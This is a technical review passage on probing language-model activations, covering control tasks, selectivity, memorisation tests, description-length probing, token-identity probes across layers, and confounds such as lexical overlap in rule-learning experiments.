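A control task and a token-identity probe both require a probe to tell words apart. The control task measures how well the probe can attach arbitrary labels to words, while the token-identity probe measures how well the words themselves can be identified from the model's representations.

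In Hewitt and Liang's table, limiting the linear probe to ten directions cut its accuracy on random tags from 71.2% to 64.0%. The activations hadn't changed, so they held as much information about the words as before. A low control score can therefore support the claim that a probe isn't relying on memorised words, but not the claim that the model has discarded them.

Even when the two probes have the same form, perfect token-identity accuracy doesn't guarantee high control accuracy. For example, if the activations of 20 words are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, a linear token-identity probe can identify every word by giving each one a direction that points straight at it. If the control task assigns each word one of two labels at random, a linear probe can only separate the labels with a single straight line. The two labels are scattered around the circle, so the probe will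 get many words wrong. Real activations have many more dimensions, which makes such failures less likely with a small vocabulary.

To check whether the rule probe succeeded by memorising, a researcher needs a control task with the same probe and the same number of labels. A token-identity probe, preferably a strong one, instead tests the claim that the activations no longer encode the words. Zhang and colleagues' second probe is a token-identity probe, so its accuracy doesn't directly measure how well their rule probe could have memorised.

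### Comparing seen and unseen words

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise. Rosa and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how much a probe memorises on the real task. In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, they kept the real labels and compared the probe's accuracy on words that were in its training data with its accuracy on words that weren't.

The obvious way to do this is unfair, because the words missing from a training set are mostly rare ones. Their method makes the two groups comparable:

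- Split the training sentences at random into two halves and train the probe on one of them.
- Count a word as seen if it occurs only in that half, and as unseen if it occurs only in the other.
- Ignore words that occur in both, and compare the probe's test accuracy on seen and unseen words.

Words are assigned to the two halves at random, so a gap between the two accuracies comes from the probe having been trained on the word. Rosa and colleagues applied the method to parts of speech in a Czech-to-English translation model. They probed both its fixed word embeddings and its encoder output, which also depends on the rest of the sentence. They averaged the results over ten random splits for each setting.

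A linear probe trained on the word embeddings from 50 sentences was 98.5% accurate on words seen in training and 74.3% accurate on unseen ones, a gap of about 24 points. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to 5.4 points. When the linear probe was trained on the encoder's output instead, the gap was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and disappeared with 30,000. An MLP probe on the same output still had a gap of 1.6 points at the largest training size.

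Rosa and colleagues write that the effect is stronger with the more powerful probe. Their figures support this for the encoder's output, but on the word embeddings the linear probe had the larger gap between seen and unseen words at every training size. It did about as well as the MLP on seen words when training data was scarce, and worse on unseen ones. A simple probe memorises less only if it can find the general pattern, and here the MLP seems to have found more of it.

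The method's main weakness is its bias towards rare words. A word that occurs in k training sentences is unseen only if all k sentences fall in the other half, which has a probability of roughly (1/2)ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for a word in ten sentences. The method therefore provides almost no evidence about common words, which are the easiest to memorise.

A rule experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researcher chooses the words. The equivalent comparison sets the rule probe's held-out accuracy within the vocabulary it was trained on against its accuracy on a different vocabulary. The gap would show how much of the accuracy depends on particular words, although it would also include any part of the rule that the model encodes differently for each vocabulary.

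### Description-length probing

Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the number of training sentences lowered accuracy on random tags more than on real ones. A general pattern takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used this idea to build a measure called minimum description length probing. They had pointed out that a probe's accuracy can be similar on genuine and random labels (cited in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, 2025). Their measure also counts the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

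Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, the sender transmits the first n₁ labels without any help from a probe, at log₂K bits each. Both people then train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch, and they retrain after every batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, so a confident correct prediction is nearly free. The total is

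L = n₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum runs over the remaining labels and pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the batches before label i. If the activations make the property easy to read, the probe learns it early and the total is small. Barez and colleagues describe this as a shift from whether a probe can extract a property to how easily it can. That is close to the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues wanted researchers to define.

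A probe that memorises many words has a long description length. With six random labels, an ideal memoriser needs log₂6 ≈ 2.58 bits the first time each word appears and almost none after that. This adds up to about 26,000 bits for 10,000 words, but only 52 bits for a rule experiment with 20 words, compared with 310 bits for sending 120 labels without a probe. A short description is therefore weak evidence against memorisation when the vocabulary is small. Description length also depends on the activations, since words that are easier to identify take fewer bits to memorise.

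### When the test words are all new

A probe can't look up the labels of test words that were absent from its training data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which investigates why language models are bad at counting letters, such as the p's in "apple". Their linear probes read the count from a model's activations with over 80% accuracy at most layers, although the models' own answers were often wrong. They put each word in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and left out control tasks, arguing that these have no purpose when the split already prevents memorisation. They add that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise, and that a token's index in the vocabulary does not reveal its spelling.

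Their central point is right. In a control task with new test words, s is zero in the formula for the ceiling, so the probe can only guess. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance. For Zhang and colleagues' cross-vocabulary test with six rules, it would be accuracy minus about 16.7 points, which gives no more information than the original accuracy.

With some measures, subtracting the control score can make a probe look better than it is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* includes tasks about short word sequences in which no sequence appears in both training and test data. It scores them by R², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse. The control R² was negative throughout, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score. For example, a probe with a real R² of 0.5 and a control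 R² of −0.2 would get a selectivity of 0.7.

Datta and colleagues' guarantee is narrower than they suggest, though. In their tests on whole words, the training and test sets had no words in common but could share tokens. They call the guarantee especially robust for words made of several tokens, because the combination of tokens is new, but a suffix such as "ness" can end many different words and always contributes two s's. A probe that read the final token could learn this from the training words and use it on new ones. Their test on individual tokens avoids the problem because no token is shared, and accuracy there was even higher in the one model for which they compare the two. More generally, splitting by word stops a probe from memorising words, but the probe can still use anything the training and test words have in common.

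### How researchers use selectivity now

Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines among the reporting standards for probing studies, but they describe the task more loosely than Hewitt and Liang's original. They have researchers assign random labels "to inputs" rather than to word types. Hewitt and Liang deliberately gave each word the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels and apply them to new sentences. If an input occurs only once, the probe can't reuse its random label.

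Both versions are in use. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) follows the original and gives each word type a random tag. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about images, gives each question a random answer letter and scores the probe by five-fold cross-validation. If each question appears only once, no probe can predict the random letters for held-out questions better than chance, however much it memorises. The selectivity, which is more than 25 points at one position and less than 10 at another, still shows where the answer is decodable, but it can't show that the probe has a low capacity for memorising, which the control is meant to establish.

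A control can also expose shortcuts other than memorising words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a property as decodable only if the probe beats its control. On a task about object colours, MLP probes for six models placed the right answer in their top ten at least 82% of the time. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do this by learning the possible colours and ignoring the object. The control probes did as well or better in every model, scoring 88.2% against the real probe's 82.4% in one version of Llama, so the paper rejected all six results.

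The most useful development for rule experiments is designing the control around the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed states along a model's written reasoning. Because success rates vary with a state's position, a probe could score well by reading the position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

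The same method would work for Zhang and colleagues' items, whose last three words narrow six rules down to two. If the rule labels were shuffled among training items with the same three-word pattern, a probe could still learn which two rules go with each pattern, but not which of the two is correct. An ordinary control with random word labels would not detect this shortcut.

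## What token-identity probes find at different depths

If token-identity accuracy falls in the middle layers during a rule experiment, the model may have replaced the words with a rule, but accuracy might also fall in those layers for any input. Several groups have trained token-identity probes on ordinary text, which has no ABBA pattern, and their results provide a baseline.

### Three kinds of token-identity probe

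The probe in Zhang and colleagues' paired experiment chooses among the few words in one vocabulary, with separate weights for each. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) scaled this design up to the entire vocabularies of Llama-2-7b (32,000 tokens) and Llama-3-8b (128,000) in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained their probes on 428,000 tokens of text, about three per vocabulary entry for Llama-3-8b, so many rare tokens must have had few examples or none.

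A lexeme probe is coarser. A lexeme is a word regardless of its ending, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" share a label. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fitted a linear lexeme probe with ridge regression, which finds the weights in one step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is the activation vector for one training word. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column for that word's lexeme and 0 in every other column. The penalty λ keeps the weights small.

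The third kind has no separate weights for each word. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) from a layer's states back to the model's own input embeddings. If h is the state at one position and eᵥ is the embedding of token v, the probe computes

z = Wh + b

sᵥ = (z · eᵥ) / (‖z‖ ‖eᵥ‖)

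p(v | h) = exp(αsᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(αsᵤ)

The score sᵥ is the cosine of the angle between z and the embedding, and α is a learned scale. W starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so before training the probe picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to h. A weak penalty, λ‖W − I‖², discourages W from moving far from the identity.

Because every token shares the same W and b, this probe can identify tokens absent from its training data. This would help in a rule experiment, where a classifier trained on V₁ has no labels for the words in V₂. A researcher could train the affine map on ordinary text and apply it to both vocabularies. Training it only on the rule items would not work well, because W has nearly 17 million entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues had only 120 items per vocabulary.

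### Current, previous or next token

Feucht and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the current token, each of the three before it, and the one after it. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens gradually fell with depth in Llama-2-7b, while accuracy for the next token rose. Whether token information rises or falls across layers can therefore depend on which token the probe predicts.

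Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, had found the same exchange without a classifier. They grouped the states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a state's cluster gave about its token. In a left-to-right language model, information about the input token decreased with depth and information about the next token increased. In a masked model, which is trained to output the token at the current position, information about that token decreased and then returned in the top two layers. The final layers seem to encode the token the model has to output.

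This causes a problem for rule experiments, because the next word can match the current one. In three of Zhang and colleagues' six rules (AABB, ABAA and ABBB), the missing fourth word repeats the last visible word. If the model predicts correctly, a probe for the last visible word could succeed in late layers by detecting the model's prediction of the fourth word. Scoring the probe separately on rules that end in a repetition and those that end in a switch would help reveal this.

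The interpretation of Rizwan and colleagues' results also depends on which token their probe predicts. They write in the main text that it predicts the current token, but in an appendix they describe training sequences with a next-token shift. The current token is the more plausible target because accuracy was high in the earliest layers, where a model has done little of the computation needed to predict the next token.

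### Words made of several tokens

Feucht and colleagues found a much sharper drop at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits up, where probe accuracy for both the current and the previous tokens fell rapidly in the early layers. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much alone. The same drop occurred at the ends of names such as "Star Wars", but the first and middle tokens showed a weaker drop.

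Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a sign that the model is assembling tokens into a meaningful unit. They checked whether the probes' training data contained too few names, and found that names and other sequences occurred at similar rates. Using erasure to identify such units worked less well. They used a score based on the drop in probe confidence between layers 1 and 9 to pick out likely units from Wikipedia articles. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences selected with Llama-2-7b, but only 5% with Llama-3-8b.

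Li and Subramani's results fit the idea that models assemble words from their tokens. They probed each word at its last token, and in Russian text the linear probe's lexeme accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.5% at the start of the network to 96.0% a quarter of the way through. This is probably because the last token often doesn't identify a Russian word until attention brings in information from the earlier tokens. Information about a word can therefore increase in the same layers where information about its tokens decreases.

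A model can also reconstruct a token it never received. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes models that received text as individual characters. Their states, when decoded with the input embeddings, yielded 51.1% to 96.8% of the distinct tokens that normal tokenization would have produced, depending on the model and dataset.

If some words had several tokens, token-identity accuracy could fall in early layers only because the model was combining their tokens. Rule experiments that use only single-token words avoid this problem.

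### Lexemes and inflections in 25 models

Li and Subramani studied 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer they trained a linear probe and a small MLP to predict a word's lexeme, and another pair to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense. These are the linear probe's lexeme accuracies for seven of the models on English text, in per cent:

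| Model | Start | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

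Li and Subramani describe the trend as a decline with depth, which fits the first three models well. But in Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, accuracy drops by the middle of the network and partly recovers by three-quarters depth. Llama's accuracy hardly changes between a quarter and three-quarters depth. The word does not become close to unreadable in the middle layers of any of these models, even though the probe has to choose among thousands of lexemes.

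The linear probe predicted English inflection with between 89.7% and 98.2% accuracy in every model at all five depths. The English inflection task has only eight labels, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that the difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap between accuracy on inflection and on word identity. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that models keep grammar and discard words.

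The MLP results also show how much the conclusion depends on the probe. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identified 61.0% of lexemes and the MLP identified 90.1%, so using only the linear probe would have greatly underestimated how much information about the words remained. The gap was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B, where the linear probe identified 69.4% and the MLP identified 73.2%.

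Two of their other measurements are directly relevant to the paired experiment. They compared lexeme accuracy on the residual stream with accuracy on the output of the attention heads. In the middle layers, it was roughly 20–40% on the attention outputs and closer to 60–90% on the residual stream. Attention output is only part of a layer's update, but the result supports the concern that a component can carry little information about a word while the residual stream carries a lot.

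Li and Subramani also measured how many principal components were needed to explain the variance in the activations. In the middle of Pythia-6.9B, a single component explained 90% of the variance, yet the linear probe still identified 86.5% of lexemes. They link such collapses to a few dimensions with unusually large values. Those dimensions can dominate the variance while the rest still distinguish the words, so a layer that appears low-dimensional by this measure may still encode word identity.

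### Why selectivity is low for lexical identity

Li and Subramani write that selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones, stayed close to zero for lexemes. They infer that high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. For English, "close to zero" slightly overstates the result, because the linear probe's selectivity for lexemes was mostly between 10 and 18 points beyond the start of the network. Its selectivity for inflection was still far higher, at about 35 to 68 points over the same depths.

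Low selectivity is what we should expect here, because naming a word is itself a word-to-label task. Suppose that each word is its own label, and that the control task gives each word a different random label. The control task then only renames the labels. In the ridge regression formula, this replaces Y with YP, where P is a matrix that reorders the columns. The new weights are

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀYP = WP

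The probe makes the same predictions under new names, so its accuracy is identical and its selectivity is exactly zero, whether it identifies every word or none.

Lexemes differ slightly from this case because several word forms can share one. A probe that has learned "walks" may find "walked" easier to label correctly, but this doesn't help when the two forms have unrelated random labels. If this explanation is right, selectivity should be higher in languages with more forms per lexeme. Li and Subramani's figures for Qwen2.5-7B at three-quarters depth mostly agree:

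| Language | Word forms per lexeme | Selectivity, linear probe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| German | 1.32 | 11.3 |
| English | 1.49 | 13.1 |
| French | 1.77 | 13.9 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 22.2 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | −1.0 |

Turkish is a clear exception. Its dataset is the smallest, with about 21,000 words compared with 193,000 for Russian, and its results are hard to interpret. Li and Subramani write that linear accuracy falls from 95% to 25%, but their linear-probe table contains no value as low as 25%. Six languages are too few to establish the pattern, and the languages differ in other ways.

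The algebra doesn't depend on the pattern across languages, though, so researchers shouldn't use selectivity to decide whether a token-identity probe has recovered the token. Chance and the same probe's accuracy on the input embeddings are better baselines.

### The mid-depth dip

Rizwan and colleagues applied their affine probe to passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to embed whole texts. Token identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle. Its readability partly recovered in later layers, then declined near the output. They report these results only as plots, so the exact size of the dip in the middle layers is unclear.

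This agrees with the lexeme accuracies for Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, which came from a different kind of probe. The dip is therefore probably not an artefact of comparing states with input embeddings.

Rizwan and colleagues used triplets of sentences to test whether words still influenced the states. Each triplet has an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. For the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase says that the building contains the parked motorcycle, and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside".

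They represented each sentence by either the average of its token states or the state at its last token, and scaled every vector to length 1. If dₗ is the distance between two sentences at layer l, and a, p and q are the anchor, paraphrase and distractor, the success rate over N triplets is

SRₗ = (1/N) Σ 1[ dₗ(a, p) < min(dₗ(a, q), dₗ(p, q)) ]

The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A layer succeeds on a triplet only if the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair. If the three distances were in random order, this would happen a third of the time.

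The test used 125,000 triplets from CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts, and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++, a dataset of image captions. In the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the averaged states often did worse in the middle layers before improving later. States at the last token stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers. Rizwan and colleagues report that failures were most common where token identity was hardest to decode. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but struggled with captions in which only an attribute or a relation changed.

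It may seem odd that shared words cause the most errors where a probe has the most trouble naming them. One explanation is that information about meaning weakens too. As a simplification, suppose that a state has separate parts for wording and meaning, so that squared distances add up across the two. Ignoring the distance between the paraphrase and the distractor, the layer succeeds when

w(a, p) − w(a, q) < m(a, q) − m(a, p)

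where w and m are the squared distances in wording and in meaning. If the left side is 4 and the right side is 5, the paraphrase is closer. If they fall to 2 and 1, the distractor is closer, even though the difference due to wording has halved.

Rizwan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They tested sentence vectors from every layer on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, and performance also dipped at intermediate depths. The triplet failures show that shared words can still determine which sentences are close together when a linear probe has difficulty identifying individual tokens. They therefore don't prove that word information grows stronger in the middle layers.

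### What the dip means for rule studies

Token-identity accuracy dips in the middle layers even on Wikipedia text and ordinary English sentences, with no rule task, so a dip in a rule experiment is expected and isn't a sign that a rule has formed. To attribute any of the dip to the rule, a researcher would need to show that it is deeper than it would be without the rule. One way is to keep the last word of each item, shuffle the earlier words so that they follow no rule, and run the same probe again. If the dip is just as deep, the rule didn't cause it.

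Researchers should measure the background separately for each model. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and Subramani found almost no dip in the middle of that model with their lexeme probe. A clear mid-model dip on rule items would therefore be more interesting in Llama than in Gemma or Qwen. If the rule study uses residual updates, researchers should measure the background on those too, since most of the results above come from the residual stream.

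Two items' representations could still be close together because the items share words, even if a linear probe can't identify those words. This overlap could affect any measure based on distances, such as CKA. A low token-identity score is therefore not enough to rule out word-based explanations for a rule probe's success within one vocabulary.

More powerful decoders make it even harder to defend the claim that words disappear. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different states in decoder-only transformers, the type used for most language models. It also describes an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's states at every position. Unlike a linear readout, the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one produces the right state.

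*Rep2Text* (2025) attempts the harder task of recovering text from a single last-token state. For 16-token Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered text matched the original wording best around layers 10 to 15 out of 32, though the best layer varied between models. Recovery was approximate. For example, one reconstruction had the right kind of film award but the wrong year. Still, these layers, which researchers often associate with abstraction, contained a lot of recoverable detail about the input.

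### The case that middle layers become more abstract

The dip can't establish abstraction by itself. The strongest other evidence is the result from Cheng and colleagues described earlier, in which probes for grammar and meaning did well in the layers where probes for surface features did worse.

Li and Subramani also probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at different points in training. In both models, lexeme accuracy was higher early in training than later, especially in deeper layers, while inflection accuracy remained high. Training seems to make individual words harder to identify from the models' representations while preserving some of the words' grammatical properties. Li and Subramani cite Skean and colleagues (2025), who found that intermediate layers often provide more useful representations for other tasks than the final layer.

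Skean and colleagues associated the best representations with a compressed region in the middle of the network. Rizwan and colleagues instead found that this region performed poorly on tests of meaning, and that later layers, where the representations expand again, performed better. They place this region at about 40–60% of the model's depth, whereas Cheng and colleagues' peak began well before that in most models. The papers may therefore disagree partly because they call different layers "the middle" and partly because they test meaning differently.

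I think the evidence supports a general but uneven shift across layers from surface features towards grammar and meaning. This shift doesn't show that the middle layers represent ABBA independently of its words. A model can encode that "walked" is a past-tense verb without encoding whether it matches a word three positions earlier. Cross-vocabulary transfer tests that relation directly, so it is much better evidence for an abstract rule than a drop in token-identity accuracy.

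## Lexical overlap and other cues that imitate a rule

Cross-vocabulary transfer is strong evidence for an abstract rule only if nothing except the rule connects the labels in one vocabulary to the labels in the other. Other properties of the input can make the same connection. If c is such a property, or cue, and y is the rule, a probe can profit from c when the activations encode it and

p(y | c) ≠ p(y)

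in both the training and the test items, with the difference in the same direction. Researchers can remove the cue by balancing it across the rules, holding it constant, or making sure that its link with the rule doesn't carry over to the test items. They have to notice it before they can do any of this.

### Words that recur in training and test data

The crudest cue is a word shared across examples. Classifiers can be trained to recognise hypernymy, the relation between a category and its members, from the vectors of two words. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), Levy and colleagues found that these classifiers did well largely by learning which single words tend to be categories, which they called lexical memorization.

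*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) illustrates the problem using a training set that contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled positive. From these pairs, a classifier may learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal". It could then accept "screen" as a kind of animal, an example from *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019). The trained models in *HyperLex* (2016) gave a high score to (plant, animal).

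The form of a simple classifier makes this likely. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, represented a pair of words by the difference between their vectors, v₂ − v₁. A linear classifier on this difference computes

w · (v₂ − v₁) = w · v₂ − w · v₁

A linear probe trained on two words side by side adds up a score for each word. It has no term that depends on whether the two belong together, so it cannot compare them. This limit counts in favour of linear rule probes, because their success on a task that requires comparing the words is evidence that the activations hold more than the words side by side.

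Probes can also memorise words from contextual activations. In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) examined what translation systems encode about the grammatical form of words. According to *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Bisazza and Tump observed that a probe could predict even a random dummy feature with high accuracy when the same words appeared in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, published a year later, rely on the same effect.

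Bisazza and Tump addressed this by splitting the vocabulary at random, training the probe on the activations of words in one half, testing it on words in the other, and averaging over several splits. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* points out a possible leak in this method: the sentences stay whole, so the activation for a training word such as "dog" may carry information about a neighbouring test word such as "barked". Zhang and colleagues' rule items avoid this leak because every word in an item comes from the same vocabulary.

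Separate training and test vocabularies may not be enough if the researcher also has to choose settings. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* gives the validation set, used for tuning, its own vocabulary. When the validation and training sets shared words, tuning favoured memorisation, and the classifier did worse on new words. A rule study that picks its best layer or penalty strength needs a third vocabulary for the same reason, because picking them on the training vocabulary favours memorisation and picking them on the test vocabulary inflates the reported transfer.

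Researchers can also reverse the old associations instead of removing them. Li and Webb did this to the language models they trained from scratch on ABA and ABB. In the most biased condition, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. The model could then identify the rule from the third word of the complete example without comparing it with the first two, since a word reserved for role A in third place meant ABA.

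At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two halves of the vocabulary and left the rules unchanged. Models trained on the biased data with a 100-token vocabulary were nearly perfect on ordinary items but failed on reversed ones. Models with larger vocabularies passed both tests despite the same bias. The presence of a cue therefore doesn't prove that a learner relied on it, but a reversal test can show whether it did. The same test would work on a probe. If a probe trained on biased items to distinguish two rules scores well below 50% on reversed ones, it was relying on token identity.

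### Variants of the same word

Splitting a vocabulary by token can leave near-duplicates on both sides of the split. Tokenizers often have separate entries for "cat", "Cat" and "cat" with a space before it, so the two sides can share a word without sharing a token.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers trained linear probes on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. This matrix has a row of numbers for each token and turns the model's final state into a score for every possible next token. From a token's row, the probes had to decide whether the token belonged to a broad category, such as nouns for animals. The researchers used 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and put two-thirds of the tokens in the training set and the rest in the test set.

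When they assigned tokens to the sets individually, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant of the same word in the training set. They then repeated the experiment with all variants of a word on the same side of the split. These are the results for the fully trained model, scored by balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing:

| | Split by token | Variants kept together |
|---|---|---|
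| Median over 35 categories | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Nouns for relations | above chance | 0.500 |

The median barely moved, so most of the categories were real. But the probe for relation nouns, a category whose 24 tokens came from only 14 words, had depended entirely on variants. A small average effect can hide a complete failure in one category, especially a small one. Rule experiments are usually small, so researchers should look at each rule separately.

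The leak also grew during training. Keeping variants together made almost no difference early on, at steps 256 and 512, but lowered the typical category's accuracy by about 0.04 at the end. One likely reason is that the rows for "cat" and "Cat" became more alike as the model learned that they are the same word. Similarly, if a model's early layers make variants more alike, variant leakage will be greatest after those layers. A transfer curve could then rise in the middle of the network, where researchers expect to find abstract rules, because the probe was trained on variants of the test words.

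Grouping by word takes little effort, but the researcher has to decide what counts as the same word. He and colleagues grouped tokens by their lowercase spelling, which treats "teach" and "teacher" as unrelated. For their separate probes of subject number, they grouped sentences by the dictionary form of the subject, so "key" and "keys" were always in the same group. Researchers studying a rule should be at least as strict, and with a multilingual model they should also check the two vocabularies for translations of the same word.

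### Words with similar meanings

Two vocabularies can also have different words with similar vectors. The probe described earlier memorised "bee", "jar" and "cup" as signs of ABBA and three other words as signs of ABAB. If the test vocabulary contains "wasp", whose embedding has a cosine of 0.7 with that of "bee" and is at right angles to the other five, "wasp" gets a score of 0.7. The probe then labels an item ending in "wasp" as ABBA, although the word was not in its training data. If ABBA items in both vocabularies tend to end in insect names, this reliance on similar embeddings looks like successful transfer.

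*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that hypernymy classifiers may learn which regions of the vector space belong to typical category words, rather than memorising exact words. The paper treats this as a sign that they can abstract away from particular words, but also notes wide agreement that such classifiers fail to capture the relation between the two words. The classifiers generalise to new words using a property of only one word in the pair.

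Vylomova and colleagues found a similar failure with other relations. They trained a classifier for each relation, then added random word pairs to its test set. The past-tense classifier accepted (turn, took), presumably because "turn" looks like a present-tense verb and "took" like a past-tense one. The part-whole classifier accepted so many random pairs that only 13% of the pairs it accepted were correct.

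To fix this, they added two kinds of negative example to the training data. One reversed the order of a correct pair. The other replaced the second word with a random word from the same relation, for example turning (know, knew) into (know, took). Both words are still of the right type, so the classifier can reject the pair only by checking whether they match. For parts and wholes, precision rose from 13% to 95%, while recall fell from 96% to 84%.

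Vylomova and colleagues then repeated the test with no words shared between training and test data, and added up to five random pairs for every real one. As the number of random pairs grew, precision (the share of accepted pairs that were correct) fell quickly for the ordinary classifiers but only slightly for those trained with negative examples, although the latter missed many more true pairs. Removing shared words was therefore not enough to make a classifier learn the relation.

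In a rule experiment, the equivalent of a shuffled pair is the same words arranged in another pattern. If every word x comes last equally often under every rule, then p(y | x) = p(y). For any property c that depends only on the last word, such as its meaning, frequency or spelling,

p(y | c) = Σₓ p(y | x) p(x | c) = p(y)

Balancing the words therefore also balances all their properties, including those the researcher hasn't thought of. This is an advantage over a disjoint vocabulary, which removes the words but can leave their properties in place.

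The proof covers only one position. A dataset could use every word equally often and still put related words together under ABBA ("cat dog dog cat") and unrelated ones under ABAB ("cat map cat map"). A probe could then distinguish the rules by whether the two words are related in meaning. Researchers can prevent this by applying every rule to every ordered pair of words, so that "cat, dog" and "dog, cat" each appear in all six patterns. Random sampling has roughly the same effect in a large dataset. Hand-written items are riskier because people tend to choose words that go together.

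### Invented words

Replacing content words with invented ones also removes semantic cues, while keeping sentences grammatical. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used such sentences to test probes for sentence structure that had been trained on ordinary English. The probes did worse on these sentences than on ordinary ones for every language model tested, though in most cases they still beat their baselines. Some of their accuracy on ordinary sentences had apparently come from the meanings of the words.

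A probe's accuracy may drop on invented words because the probe relied on meaning, or because the language model processed the unfamiliar text less well. In a rule experiment, the model's own answers help separate these explanations. If the model still completes the pattern correctly but the probe fails, the model has the information it needs, and the probe relied on something that doesn't carry over to invented words.

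Invented words are also awkward to use with a pretrained model because its tokenizer usually splits them into several tokens, which causes the problems with multi-token words described earlier. Drawing random tokens from the vocabulary, as Yang and colleagues did, is more practical. These tokens still have meanings, but the meanings have no systematic connection with the rule. Li and Webb trained models from scratch on arbitrary tokens, so the tokens had no prior meaning.

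### Shared sources and templates

Two sets of items can share no words and still come from the same source. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knew the language, using seven embedding models and nine collections of learner essays in seven languages. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement.

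The probes scored 0.587 on average when training and test essays came from the same mix of collections, but only 0.379 when the researchers held out an entire collection for testing. The researchers also trained a baseline on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 when a collection was held out.

Learners in one collection often answered the same exam question, so a probe could infer an author's level from the essay's topic. Holding out a collection removes that link, but it also changes the language, the task, the raters and the mix of levels. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that much of the original accuracy depended on the source of the essays, but it doesn't identify which feature mattered.

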